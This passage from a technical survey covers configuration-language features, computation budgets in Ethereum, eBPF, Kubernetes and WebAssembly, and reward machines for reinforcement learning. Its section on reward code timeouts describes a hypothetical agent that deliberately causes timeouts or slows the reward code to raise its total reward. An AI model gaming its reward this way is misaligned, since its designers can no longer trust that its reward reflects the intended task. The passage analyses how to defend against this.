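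The loops can nest, but they only expand into an ordinary template. AWS applies its limits on template size and number of resources after expansion, so a short template cannot create an unlimited amount of work. When loops arrived, a template could have at most 500 resources. Three nested loops of ten items each, with one resource inside, would produce 1,000 and exceed the limit.

Even so, AWS's own tools took nearly three years to support `Fn::ForEach`. いわさ (2026) reports that the build and validation commands in AWS SAM, a command-line tool, failed on templates containing it until version 1.160.0. SAM can now expand the loops and then process the resulting standard template, but this is off by default, according to AWS's *CloudFormation language extensions support*.

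### A small convenience and its effect on a security tool

GitHub Actions runs automated tasks, such as tests and software releases, from YAML files called workflows. GitHub's *Actions* (2025) called anchors "a top request" from users. *GitHub Actions finally supports YAML anchors (but not really)* (Frenck, 2025) reports that users had waited four years and that the request had more than 1,650 reactions. Frenck maintains Home Assistant, an open-source home automation system whose workflows became 298 lines shorter with anchors.

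Frenck was still disappointed because GitHub had left out merge keys, which let an author copy a block and change individual fields. Other services, including GitLab, support them. Frenck accused GitHub of following only half of the YAML specification, but merge keys come from a draft for YAML 1.1, and version 1.2 dropped them.

Anchors caused bugs in zizmor, a tool that checks workflows for security mistakes without running them. Trail of Bits' *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026) explains that an anchor in one place can change what happens elsewhere in the file. For example, zizmor put the contents of an aliased list item directly into the list, so it could crash or report a problem on the wrong line. It also crashed when a file defined the same anchor twice, which YAML allows.

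Trail of Bits, a security company, worked with zizmor's maintainers for three months to fix these and other bugs. They tested the tool on 41,253 workflows from popular repositories. Only 43 (about 0.1%) used anchors, but these included workflows from Bitcoin Core and Home Assistant. A single badly configured workflow can expose an organisation's passwords. In March 2026, attackers used one to steal credentials from the project behind Trivy, a security scanner, and then put a back door in LiteLLM, a widely used software package.

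Anchors don't add any computational power, but supporting them meant rewriting a tool built on the assumption that each line described one thing. Frenck considers this acceptable, since tools for GitLab had already adapted, but advises against using anchors for permissions and passwords because a reviewer can check explicit copies more easily. In ordinary settings, however, Google's engineers argue that the few important differences are hard to see among many duplicated lines.

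### General-purpose programs, their tests and their defects

In *Automated Infrastructure as Code Program Testing*, Sokolowski, Spielmann and Salvaneschi (2024) distinguish two kinds of general-purpose front end. With AWS CDK and CDK for Terraform, a program runs first and generates a JSON file, which CloudFormation or Terraform then deploys. The program has no access to what happens during deployment. With Pulumi, the program and the deployment run together, so the program can use values, such as a server's address, that exist only after the cloud has created a resource.

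Their example of Pulumi's added difficulty is a website that displays a random word from a list of three. The program asks for a random number from 0 to 3, but the words are numbered 0 to 2, so the program fails if the result is 3. Pulumi's preview does not find the bug, because the random number does not exist until deployment and the preview skips any code that needs it. If all four numbers are equally likely, a test deployment also misses the bug three times out of four.

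A developer could find the bug by replacing each cloud resource with a mock, a stand-in that returns made-up results. But realistic mocks take a lot of work to write and can easily become more complex than the program. Sokolowski and colleagues built ProTI, a tool that creates mocks automatically and runs the program many times with different mock results. On Pulumi programs from GitHub that passed its checks, each run took about a quarter of a second on average, so ProTI could try hundreds of cases in a few minutes at most.

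Most such programs have no tests. Of 12,945 public Pulumi projects in August 2022, 118 had unit tests, which check parts of a program in isolation, and 22 had tests of a complete deployment. Across all three front ends, about 25% of programs had some kind of test, compared with more than half of public software projects in general. Sokolowski and colleagues attribute the higher rate of testing among CDK programs to the CDKs' two-step design, which makes mocks unnecessary. The CDKs also put a sample test in every new project, and the researchers may have counted some samples that nobody had filled in, because they identified tests by file types and keywords.

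Downloads of the front ends' core JavaScript packages rose from 11 million in 2020 to 146 million in 2023, although automated systems account for an unknown number of these. Public code suggests that Terraform's own language remained more common. *TerraDS* (2024) collected HCL programs from 62,406 repositories, while a 2022 collection of programs for the three front ends covered 21,445 repositories. The comparison is rough because the collections differ in date and selection rules.

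In *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code*, Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025) examined whether general-purpose languages change the kinds of mistakes people make. They repeated an earlier study of Puppet, a restricted language for configuring servers, using programs written for Pulumi, AWS CDK and Terraform. They sorted 3,364 corrections by hand and found the same eight categories of defect. They then ran an automated classifier on 541 repositories and found that an average of 16.8% of infrastructure changes involved a defect, compared with 15.3% in the Puppet study. The most common defects were wrong settings, such as an incorrect port number.

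This similarity is unsurprising, because a more powerful language does not prevent someone from typing the wrong port. But the study is weak evidence about whether expressiveness affects the number of bugs. Its sample includes both plain HCL files and general-purpose programs, and its classifier relies largely on keywords in developers' descriptions of their changes. It also did not compare the same task in two languages.

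Adding restrictions to a general-purpose language could catch some mistakes. In *Mitigating Runtime Errors in Infrastructure as Code*, Weichselbaum (2025) argues that stricter types would prevent many failures in Pulumi programs, for example by accepting only values from a fixed list. Pulumi often does not use information about which values are valid, even when it is available.

### The end of CDK for Terraform

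HashiCorp ended support for CDK for Terraform on 10 December 2025, and its *Deprecation announcement* states that the company no longer maintains it. Thoughtworks' *CDK Terrain* (2026) reports that HashiCorp cited a lack of product-market fit, and adds that the approach was never widely adopted. Volunteers continue the project as CDK Terrain, with monthly releases as of April 2026.

One likely difficulty is that users could not ignore the underlying language. HashiCorp warned early users of CDK for Terraform that they would sometimes need to write HCL and understand the generated JSON. They therefore had to learn two systems, while HCL had already gained loops and conditionals. AWS CDK and Pulumi use the same general-purpose languages and attracted many more users, so this product's failure does not show that such front ends usually fail.

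### Generating static data and checking the result

Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* recommends using both code and data but keeping them separate. The infrastructure reads only plain static data, in a format such as JSON. People can produce this data with a program, a special configuration language or a web form. Before anything uses the data, a tool checks it for mistakes, such as a path to a directory that doesn't exist or a memory value a thousand times too large. The infrastructure's owners can also load all the generated files into a database to find out who uses a particular option.

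In the twelve-service example, the team would store both the Python program and the JSON file it prints. Adding a timeout takes one edit to the program and changes twelve places in the generated file. A reviewer can see all twelve changes, and a tool can check the ports as easily as in the original YAML.

*Statically Inferring Usage Bounds for Infrastructure as Code* (2024) applied the same idea to existing CDK programs. The researchers ran each program to generate its CloudFormation template, producing 1,062 templates with an average of about 22 resources each. Their tool calculated limits on how heavily a deployment could use its resources. It supported only 12 resource types, but it did not have to analyse any TypeScript or JavaScript.

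These checks cover only the data generated by a particular run. A program with ten yes-or-no options can produce 1,024 files, and checking one does little to show that the others are correct. The program also has to leave out anything that can be known only during deployment, which is why some users prefer Pulumi. Correct data can still fail in use. Oliveira and colleagues describe a server that matched its specification but failed a health check because of its processor limits.

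The arrangement also depends on the program finishing and producing the same file each time, so Google advises against letting it read from outside sources, such as the latest version number of some software, or change other systems while it runs. A program in a general-purpose scripting language can do both unless a sandbox blocks its access to everything else, so Google's engineers prefer an existing configuration language such as Jsonnet, which has functions and can generate JSON. A Jsonnet program can still loop forever, unlike one in Dhall, whose designers restricted the language to prevent this.

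## Limiting how long code may run instead of what it may say, from 2014

Dhall rules out endless loops by restricting the language. A host can instead allow any loop and stop a program once it has used a fixed amount of computation, called a step budget, fuel or gas. Programmers can then use a Turing-complete language, and every run still ends. Two systems that took shape in 2014 used opposite methods. Ethereum, a network that runs programs called contracts, relied on a budget, while Linux accepted only small programs that it could check in advance.

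### Gas on Ethereum

Ethereum contracts, like Bitcoin's scripts, come from strangers and have to run on many computers. Unlike scripts, contracts can loop, so Ethereum meters each operation in units called gas. An addition uses 3 units, and every transaction uses at least 21,000. The sender sets a gas limit for the transaction and pays for the gas it uses. Suppose the limit is 121,000 and a contract enters an endless loop that uses 100 gas per round. After the initial 21,000, there is enough gas left for 1,000 rounds, and then the loop stops.

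When a transaction runs out of gas, the nodes undo every change it made. The sender still pays, because the nodes have done the work. A contract can also call another contract with part of its gas. If that call runs out, the nodes undo only the call's changes, and the outer contract can continue.

Gas protects the network only if the prices match the work. In September 2016, an attacker exploited a badly underpriced operation, `EXTCODESIZE`, which looks up the size of another contract's code. It cost 20 gas but could require a slow read from disk. The attacker's transactions used it about 50,000 times per block, for roughly a million gas. Some nodes needed 20 to 60 seconds to process a block, although new blocks were supposed to arrive about every 15 seconds.

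In October, Ethereum increased the gas required for `EXTCODESIZE` to 700, so the same 50,000 lookups would have used 35 million gas, far more than a block then allowed. It also increased the gas required for other operations that read from disk. Burns (2016), in *ECIP 1015*, proposed the same changes for Ethereum Classic, which had split from Ethereum that summer.

Changing how much gas an operation uses can break existing contracts. If one contract passes a fixed amount of gas to another, an increase can make the call fail. Rootstock, a Bitcoin-linked network that runs similar contracts, expects such failures to be rare and points out that developers have been warned since 2016 not to rely on specific gas amounts.

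A price also suits only one kind of hardware. Buterin (2024) explains in *EIP-7667* that Ethereum based its prices for hash functions on ordinary processors. Some newer systems produce a cryptographic proof that a block is correct, and for them hashing takes much more work than its price reflects. Ethereum Improvement Proposals lists a plan to charge 10,000 gas for changing a stored value, up from 2,800.

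Ethereum also limits the gas in each block. This limit rose from 45 million to 60 million on 25 November 2025, after more than half of the network's validators signalled approval, according to The Block's *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M*. It had been 30 million a year earlier, and the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Priorities Update 2026* (2026) still listed it as 60 million in February.

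Until the Fusaka upgrade in December 2025, one transaction could use all of a block's gas. The upgrade capped each transaction at $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) gas, so filling a block of 60 million now takes at least four transactions. *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024) proposed the cap to make denial-of-service attacks harder and the work of processing transactions more predictable. *Fusaka Update* (Wahrstätter, 2025) adds that smaller transactions will help nodes run several at once.

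One developer objected in the discussion thread *EIP-7825* that the cap would break existing applications and damage Ethereum's reputation for stability. But the cap would have affected few transactions. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP-7825 Empirical Report* (2025) found that 96,564 of about 252 million transactions over six months (0.04%) set a limit above the cap, and that about a fifth of these did not need one that high.

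### Linux: from a ban on loops to a timer

eBPF lets people add small programs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A program that never finished could freeze the whole machine. Before the kernel runs an eBPF program, a component called the verifier therefore checks that it will end and will not misuse memory.

The verifier goes through the program's possible paths and tracks the range of values each variable could have. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* gives the example of a variable between 10 and 30. The test "is it greater than 20?" splits the path in two, with values from 10 to 20 on one and 21 to 30 on the other. If a path reaches a point that the verifier has already checked under equivalent conditions, the verifier can skip the rest of that path, much as Thompson's method merges interchangeable paths.

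The number of paths can still double at every test, so the verifier has a limit on the total number of instructions it examines. qmonnet (2021), in *Did you know?*, traces how this limit grew, and eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* dates the new kinds of loop:

| Linux version | Instructions the verifier may examine | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| 3.18 (2014) | 32,768 | none |
| 4.7 (2016) | about 64,000 | none |
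| 4.12 (2017) | about 96,000 | none |
| 4.14 (2017) | about 128,000 | none |
| 5.2 (July 2019) | 1 million | none |
| 5.3 (September 2019) | 1 million | bounded loops |
| 5.17 (2022) | 1 million | `bpf_loop`, up to 8,388,608 rounds |
| 6.4 (2023) | 1 million | iterators |

A program itself could originally have at most 4,096 instructions. Version 5.2 removed this limit for privileged users but kept it for everyone else.

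Before Linux 5.3, programmers had to make the compiler repeat a loop's body once for every iteration. The verifier now accepts a loop if it can follow every iteration, but the instructions in each iteration count towards the limit. If a loop has 20 instructions and a 16-bit field in a network packet sets the number of iterations, the verifier may have to examine 65,535 iterations, or 1.3 million instructions, so it rejects the program. The programmer can fix this by capping the loop at 100 iterations, if the first 100 bytes of the packet are enough.

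With `bpf_loop`, the verifier no longer has to follow each iteration, because the kernel runs the loop and guarantees that it ends. But these loops can be nested, so a program that the verifier correctly determines will halt can still run for an extremely long time. Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, ran a program with nested `bpf_loop` calls for 800 seconds and calculated that a larger one could run for millions of years. Even three nested loops of 8,388,608 iterations each would take almost 19,000 years at one nanosecond per iteration.

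Linux has since added an instruction, `may_goto`, that ends a loop when it reaches a limit set by the kernel, according to the kernel's *bpf* change log. At first the limit was a number of iterations. In March 2025, the Linux kernel developers added a version that ends the loop after about 250 milliseconds. In their test, an empty loop completed 590 million iterations in that time, compared with 8.4 million under the counter. The timer does not limit the whole program, which can spend more time elsewhere.

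### Proposals to drop the verifier

Jia and colleagues argued that the verifier should be removed entirely. eBPF programs can call kernel functions known as helpers, which the verifier does not check. Linux 5.18 had 249 helpers, and about a third of them could reach more than 500 other kernel functions. Jia and colleagues found 40 security-related bug fixes from 2021 and 2022, 22 in the verifier and 18 in the helpers. They called the helpers escape hatches and argued that a more expressive language would need fewer of them.

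*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to satisfy the verifier. In every case the original program was safe. In 27 cases, the developers had to split or simplify a program because it exceeded the verifier's limits. One system that speeds up a data cache needed seven programs when two would have been enough. The paper's replacement, Rex, accepts programs in the safe part of Rust, a general-purpose language whose compiler prevents most memory errors. A watchdog timer stops programs that run too long.

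Stopping a kernel program halfway is difficult because it may hold a lock that other parts of the system are waiting for. Alden (2025), in *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs*, describes an experimental patch that records each resource a program acquires, so that the kernel could release them all. A reader replied that releasing a lock may not be enough, since the program may have been partway through changing the data the lock protects.

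*SafeBPF* (2024) objects that replacing the verifier with the Rust compiler means trusting about 1.6 million lines of code, and that Rust has had vulnerabilities too. Rex has since moved back towards checking programs before they run. *Slaying the BPF Verifier* (Gattani, 2026), an abstract for a Linux conference in October, reports that the run-time protection had "considerable architectural and performance trade-offs", and presents a version that relies on the compiler. Rex was not yet part of Linux at that point.

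Another proposal, the patch series *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, keeps the verifier but moves the hardest work out of the kernel. An ordinary program searches for a proof that a suspicious path is impossible, and the kernel only checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it.

### Budgets and bans elsewhere

Starlark, the language of Google's build tool Bazel, looks like Python but has no recursion or `while` loops. Johnston (2016) asked for the reason in *Why is recursion not allowed in skylark?* (Skylark was Starlark's earlier name). A Bazel developer replied that the ban keeps build files from becoming too complicated and slow. A `for` loop goes through a copy of its list, so its body cannot extend the loop by adding items.

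The following year, a user named Matthew Woehlke posted a function in the discussion that removes a prefix from a file path. The prefix could contain `**`, which matches any number of folders, and the natural solution was for the function to call itself at each `**`. Woehlke instead wrote the function twice, which allowed one `**`, and noted that allowing $N$ of them would take $N+1$ copies. A Google engineer tried to write a version without recursion and gave up after a couple of hours. The ban on recursion remains, according to VirtusLab's *Starlark REPL / Playground*.

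Starlark's restrictions ensure that programs end, but a program can still run for a long time. A loop that runs `x = x + x` doubles the length of a list on each iteration, like Bitcoin's doubling script. The Go implementation of Starlark therefore lets a host limit the number of steps a program may run.

Kubernetes restricts both the language and the amount of computation. Users can write short rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL), which is not Turing-complete, to check settings before the system accepts them. In the Kubernetes documentation, a comparison counts as 1 unit of computation and creating a list counts as 40. The count for matching a regular expression depends on the length of the pattern times the length of the text, which is the worst case for an RE2-style engine. Kubernetes' *package cel* (2025) limits one expression to 1 million units, or about a tenth of a second,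 and a whole validation to 10 million.

For some rules, Kubernetes also estimates the worst case before accepting the rule. A rule that compares every item in a list with every other makes about 10,000 comparisons if the list is limited to 100 items. If the rule's author sets no maximum, Kubernetes assumes the longest list that fits in a 3-megabyte request, which at two bytes per item means more than two trillion comparisons. *Exceeded Your Validation Cost Budget* (Speed, 2024) discusses simple-looking rules that Kubernetes rejected because the estimate was over 100 times the limit. Declaring a maximum length is usually enough to fix this.

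WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs safely in browsers and on servers, does not restrict loops. Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, can give each one an amount of fuel, deduct some for each instruction and stop the program when none is left. It can also interrupt programs by the clock, which slows them down less, but only fuel stops a program at the same instruction every time, however busy the machine is.

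Several databases limit the number of rounds in a recursive query. The default is 100 in SQL Server and 1,000 in MySQL, and users can raise it. Winand, in *Infinite Recursion Guards*, notes that some databases stop with an error and others with only a warning. These limits don't restrict how much work each round does. If every row produces two new rows, the hundredth round alone would produce about $10^{30}$ rows.

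### What a budget makes decidable

Whether a program halts within $t$ steps on a given input is decidable, because one can run it for $t$ steps and see. But the usual question about a specification is whether any input of $n$ bits leads to a bad result within $t$ steps, which concerns every such input.

This is decidable too, since there are only $2^n$ inputs to try. But suppose a program reads 64 bits and may run for a million steps. At a billion steps per second, each run takes up to a millisecond, and all $2^{64}$ runs could take about 585 million years.

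A cleverer method may be much faster for a particular program. If the program only tests whether its input is greater than 20, a tool like the eBPF verifier needs to consider just two ranges. No known method is fast for every program, because the question is NP-complete if $n$ and $t$ are written in unary, as a row of $n$ or $t$ marks. It is in NP because one run of at most $t$ steps can confirm that an input is bad. It is NP-hard because a short program can encode the satisfiability problem, as a pattern with backreferences can. The program gives a bad result only if its input satisfies a logical formula.

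In practice, people write a budget as an ordinary number. A million takes a million marks in unary but only 20 binary digits, so even one run can take exponentially more steps than the budget has digits. With $t$ in binary, the question is EXPTIME-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

By comparison, the graph search that decides emptiness for a finite automaton covers inputs of every length at once.

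Some budgets grow with the input, as the one proposed for Bitcoin does. If inputs can have any length, whether a program accepts at least one input can then become undecidable again. A program can check whether its input is the complete record of another program's halting run, using a number of steps proportional to the input's length. This checker never exceeds its budget, but it accepts some input exactly when the other program halts.

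A limit on each call has a similar gap if the code keeps data between calls. A reward function with two unlimited counters can still simulate any program by carrying out one instruction per call.

### When reward code times out

The host also has to decide what happens when a program runs out of budget, and any choice can cause accidental failures or be exploited. Undoing everything the program did can block a useful action. In 2016, the Ethereum game GovernMental could not pay out a jackpot of about 1,100 ether because clearing its list of players took about 5 million gas and a block allowed only 4.7 million. An attacker can cause the same problem by adding entries to a list that a contract has to process.

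If the host undoes only an inner call, someone who submits transactions for other people can supply enough gas for the outer contract to record a request as completed, but too little for the request itself. Attackers can also get past a check if the host skips it when it doesn't finish, as with Snort's matching limit, or if the host ends a loop early. Once eBPF's timer has run out in one loop, later loops that use the same timer also stop at once. If the first loop reads a packet and the second looks for forbidden addresses, a packet that uses up the time in the first loop could avoid the search.

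In reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to cause timeouts. Suppose the warehouse robot earns −1 at every step until it has delivered all its crates, which takes 50 steps, and the reward code times out when the crates are in a tangled pile. If a timeout counts as 0, a robot that spends ten steps building such a pile and then stands still receives −10 in total, while one that delivers the crates receives −50.

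Other responses have problems of their own:

| Response to a timeout | Problem |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last reward | The agent can reach a high reward once and then keep the code from finishing |
| Discard the episode | Training does not discourage whatever caused the timeout |
| Give a penalty and end the episode | The agent gains if continuing would have cost it more |
| Give the lowest possible reward and continue | The agent avoids good behaviour that takes long to evaluate |

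The last option protects best against deliberate timeouts. A timeout gives the agent no more reward than a completed evaluation would have, so the agent cannot raise its total by preventing evaluations. This option requires that rewards have a minimum, and it can still distort what the agent learns. For example, if a full warehouse takes longer to evaluate than an empty one, the robot has a reason to leave crates outside.

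The designer should also limit the reward code's running time by counting steps instead of using a clock. With a clock, the same behaviour can earn different rewards on a busy machine and an idle one, and an agent might slow the reward code down if it can run its own programs on the same machine.

### The case for budgets

Someone who runs other people's code mainly needs to keep it from taking over the machine. A reader of *Bounded loops in BPF programs* (2018), an article on the Linux news site LWN, argued that a kernel program that ends after an hour is in practice as unsafe as one that never ends, and suggested limiting the number of instructions instead of proving properties of the program. The nested `bpf_loop` calls later confirmed this danger. A proof that a program halts protects the host only if it also gives a usable time limit, which an instruction limit provides without any proof.

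Budgets also let authors avoid some of the workarounds that restrictions require, such as Woehlke's duplicated function. Ethereum has run strangers' Turing-complete programs since 2015. The prices it charges for operations have needed repeated correction, but an endless loop has never been able to stop the network. If a host only needs to prevent denial of service, a budget removes the main reason to restrict the language.

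By contrast, reward designers or their colleagues usually write the code and run it on their own machines, so an endless loop is a nuisance they can fix. Code that finishes on time but rewards the wrong behaviour is a bigger danger, and a limit on running time does nothing to prevent it.

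## Reward machines and temporal logics with counters, stacks and numbers, from 2018

Someone has to write the code that computes an agent's rewards, but the learning algorithm normally receives only the rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) saw little reason to hide the code from the algorithm. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, they introduced reward machines, finite automata that output rewards, mainly so that the algorithm could use a task's structure to learn faster. Finite automata are also easy to analyse. Since 2023, other researchers have added counters, a stack, variables and arithmetic to reward machines.

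### States, events and the product with the environment

The designer of a reward machine first chooses a set of named events, such as "coffee" and "office". The labelling function $L(s, a, s')$, which can be any code, takes a state of the environment, an action and the next state, and returns the events that have just occurred.

The machine itself has a finite set $U$ of states, a starting state $u_0$ and a set $F$ of terminal states. If it is in state $u$ and the labelling function returns the events $\sigma$, it moves to state $\delta_u(u, \sigma)$. In a simple reward machine, it also outputs the number $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$ as the reward. This one is for a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations:

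| State | Events | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (no coffee) | coffee, no decoration | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | decoration | failed | 0 |
| $u_1$ (has coffee) | office, no decoration | done | 1 |
| $u_1$ | decoration | failed | 0 |

After any other events, the machine stays where it is and the reward is 0.

The robot's reward for entering the office depends on whether it has the coffee as well as on its location. Standard learning algorithms assume that the current state contains everything relevant, so the location alone is not enough. The agent can instead learn on the product of the environment and the machine, whose states are pairs $(s, u)$. When the environment moves from $s$ to $s'$, the pair becomes $(s', \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s')))$. A building with 100 squares gives 200 pairs in which the task is still in progress, and any standard algorithm can learn on them.

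The algorithm can also reuse each experience by using the events that occurred to calculate what would have happened from every other state of the machine. Suppose the robot enters the office without coffee. It gets no reward, but the same step from $u_1$ would have earned a reward of 1, so the algorithm can learn the way to the office before the robot has found the coffee. *Reward Machines* proves that Q-learning, which keeps a table of values for each state and action, still converges to the best behaviour with this replay.

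In one test, a simulated cheetah-like robot had to run back and forth between two points. With replay, it learned to complete nine laps on average. The same algorithm without replay was no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing. Replay requires one update for each state of the machine at every real step.

### The original escape hatch

In the general definition from 2018, each transition outputs a reward function instead of a number. *Reward Machines* attaches these functions to states, which makes no important difference. Each function takes $s$, $a$ and $s'$ and can contain any code, so a machine with a single state can express every ordinary reward function, but its structure then contains no information about the task. The cheetah tasks use these functions to subtract a small penalty at every step, based on how much force the robot applies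 to its joints.

This feature limits what a tool can calculate from the machine alone. *Reward Machines* gives a method for computing a potential for reward shaping, which assumes that the agent can make any events happen at will. The method works only for simple reward machines, because it has no information about the environment's states. A search for loops that earn reward has the same difficulty, unless someone supplies limits on what the functions return, such as the fact that the cheetah's penalty is never positive.

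Even with this escape hatch, a reward machine cannot base rewards on an unlimited count of past events. Toro Icarte and colleagues noted that this would require "external memory" and left it for future work. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) addresses a different gap by generalising reward machines to express noisy rewards, which machines with fixed numerical outputs cannot do.

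### Formulas that become automata

Designers who do not want to draw an automaton can write a formula in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf). Here, a trace lists the events at each step of an episode. The logic adds two operators to "and", "or" and "not". $X\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true at the next step, and $\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}\,\varphi_2$ means that $\varphi_1$ stays true until $\varphi_2$ becomes true. "Eventually $\varphi$", written $F\varphi$, is short for $\text{true}\;\mathcal{U}\,\varphi$.

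This formula tells the warehouse robot to pick up a crate, then drop it, and never to enter an unsafe area:

$$F(\text{pick} \wedge F\,\text{drop}) \wedge \neg F\,\text{unsafe}$$

One way to translate the formula into an automaton is to work out what the robot must still satisfy after each event, much as RE# does with the derivatives of a pattern. After a pick, $F\,\text{drop} \wedge \neg F\,\text{unsafe}$ remains. After the drop, only $\neg F\,\text{unsafe}$ remains, and the robot succeeds if the episode ends there. If the robot enters the unsafe area, nothing can satisfy the formula any more. The start and these three situations each become a state, and the designer can attach a reward to success.

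LTLf can express only some of the rules that finite automata can. For example, it cannot require an even number of picks. But an LTLf formula can be much shorter than the equivalent automaton, which in the worst case has a number of states doubly exponential in the formula's length.

### A times N, B, C times N

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) uses counters to provide the missing memory. A transition can also depend on whether each counter is zero, and it can add a fixed positive or negative number to each counter.

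Their main example is a grid with letters on some squares. The agent has to visit A some number of times $N$, until the letter changes to B, then visit B once and C exactly $N$ times. This automaton gives the reward for any $N$ of at least 1:

| State | Event | Counter | Change to counter | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | A | any | +1 | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | B | above 0 | none | $u_1$ | 0 |
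| $u_1$ | C | above 0 | −1 | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | none needed | 0 | none | done | 1 |

A plain reward machine needs a separate state for every count. If $N$ is at most $M$, the machine needs $M+1$ states before B, one for each number of visits to A from zero to $M$, and $M$ states after B, one for each possible number of remaining visits to C. No two of these states can be merged, because each requires a different continuation.

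| Largest $N$ | States, plain machine | States, counting automaton | Combinations of state and counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 2 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 2 | 2,001 |

The counter shortens the specification but, for the reason given in the last column, does not make the task easier to learn. The agent learns on the product of the environment, the automaton's states and the counter's values, so it faces as many combinations as with the plain machine.

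Bester and colleagues nevertheless found that their agent needed far fewer steps than agents with plain machines on a similar task, which requires visiting A $N$ times, B and C once each, and D $N$ times. But they trained a separate plain machine for each value of $N$ and a single counting automaton for all values. One plain machine covering every $N$ up to a limit would have been a fairer comparison.

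The shorter specification is still useful to people. In another task, a robot collects a random number of letters, makes one coffee for each, and delivers everything. The counting automaton needs three states and two counters. The researchers had to write a program to generate the plain machines, which they describe as hard to write and check. They also had ChatGPT produce an automaton from an English description, but that task was to deliver exactly one letter, so it needed no counter.

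Bester and colleagues define automata that are Turing-complete with two counters. They present this as an advantage because the reward can then depend on any computable property of the agent's history. Turing-completeness also makes emptiness undecidable if episodes have no maximum length.

More counters also make learning harder. With three states and two counters that can each reach 1,000, full replay requires about three million updates after every step the robot takes. Bester and colleagues suggest replaying only the counter values that have already occurred.

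### Numbers with limits

Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, also wanted shorter specifications but kept their machines finite. If a robot can collect several boxes in any order, a plain machine needs a state for each possible set of collected boxes, which means 256 states for eight boxes and 1,048,576 for twenty.

Their numeric reward machine replaces the separate boxes with a variable that counts how many are left. The machine receives only one of three signals: the number has gone down, it has reached its target, or neither. Two states and a terminal state are then enough for any number of boxes. Each variable must be a whole number within fixed limits and may only decrease.

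An agent cannot learn directly from this machine, because the same state covers many stages of the task and learning in one stage would overwrite what the agent had learned in the others. A translator therefore expands the machine into a plain reward machine. Like the crate automaton's daily quota, the numeric variable shortens the specification without adding new computations. In tests, the expanded machines for more than five boxes did not fit in memory.

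Levina and colleagues reduced the learning problem by changing the machine's structure. An agenda reward machine labels each state with the subtasks that remain, so the translator can merge equivalent states. A coupled reward machine then splits each of these states into one per remaining subtask. With eight boxes, the agent learns nine skills, one for reaching each box and one for reaching the delivery station. It chooses the order separately, using a table of estimates of how many steps it would take to finish the task with each choice. The table can still grow quickly, but each entry is a single number.

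The coupled machine learned the best route with both two and eight boxes. It was the only method that succeeded in a harder version of the cheetah task, which had four positions to reach in any order.

The same experiments showed a limit of replay. Once the robot has collected a box, the box disappears, and entering its square no longer produces an event. If the algorithm replays that step from a machine state in which the box has not yet been collected, it wrongly learns that going to the square achieves nothing. Replay therefore depends on an assumption about the environment that a tool cannot check from the machine alone.

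### One stack instead of two counters

In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues deliberately chose a machine less powerful than one with two counters, calling it "a more modest enhancement" of the original reward machine. It adds one stack, and each transition can read the top symbol and replace it with a string of symbols. The machine must be deterministic.

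In one example, a robot searches a maze for treasure and has to return by the same path. The machine pushes a symbol onto its stack for each move on the way in. On the way out, the top symbol determines the next move, and the machine removes that symbol once the robot has made the move.

They avoided counters because counters would make learning harder, not because of decidability. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of stack symbols, $n$ the length of an episode, $m$ the largest number of symbols that one transition can add, and $e$ the largest number of consecutive silent transitions (those that need no event) that can add symbols. The stack can then hold at most $nm(e+1)$ symbols. If $\Gamma$ has at least two symbols, an agent that sees the whole stack may have to distinguish on the order of $|\Gamma|^{nm(e+1)}$ stacks. If it sees only the top $k$ symbols, the number is on the order of $|\Gamma|^k$,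 however long the episode.

With four directions, 20 steps, one symbol per step and no silent transitions, there are $(4^{21}-1)/3$ possible stacks, or about 1.5 trillion. An agent that sees only the top symbol distinguishes five cases, the four directions and the empty stack.

Counters handle the maze badly. They have to store the path as a number in base 4, so the counter's value grows exponentially with the path. Each transition can add only a fixed amount, so recording one move may take an enormous number of additions. As in Minsky's construction, this makes the machine very slow, and here it has to run during training. Varricchione and colleagues compared four agents:

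| Agent | 5 × 5 maze | 10 × 10 maze | 20 × 20 maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, top symbol only | learned | learned | learned |
| Whole stack | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters with replay | failed | failed | failed |

When counter values grow exponentially, so does the number of replays, which probably explains the last row. On the task with A, B and C, where a counter stays small, the counting agent with replay did about as well as the agent that observed only the top symbol. The top-symbol agent needs to observe only whether any visits to C remain, not how many. A counting agent could use the same shortcut if it observed only whether its counter was zero.

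In one test, agents also did better the more of the stack they could see. The task had one to five paint stains, the machine pushed one symbol per stain, and the agent had to order the right amount of soap. Only the agent that could see the whole stack learned to do so every time.

Varricchione and colleagues give a procedure for checking whether the top $k$ stack symbols are enough. It computes the best behaviour for the full product, then compares all situations that differ only below those symbols. If these situations have equal values and the same best actions, the top $k$ symbols are enough. In practice, the procedure needs a maximum stack size and has to build the huge table that using only the top $k$ symbols was meant to avoid.

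The condition is also stricter than necessary. With discounting, having two visits to C left is worth more than having ten left, so the values differ and the task with A, B and C fails the check. But the best action is the same in both cases, and the agent needs only the top symbol to choose it.

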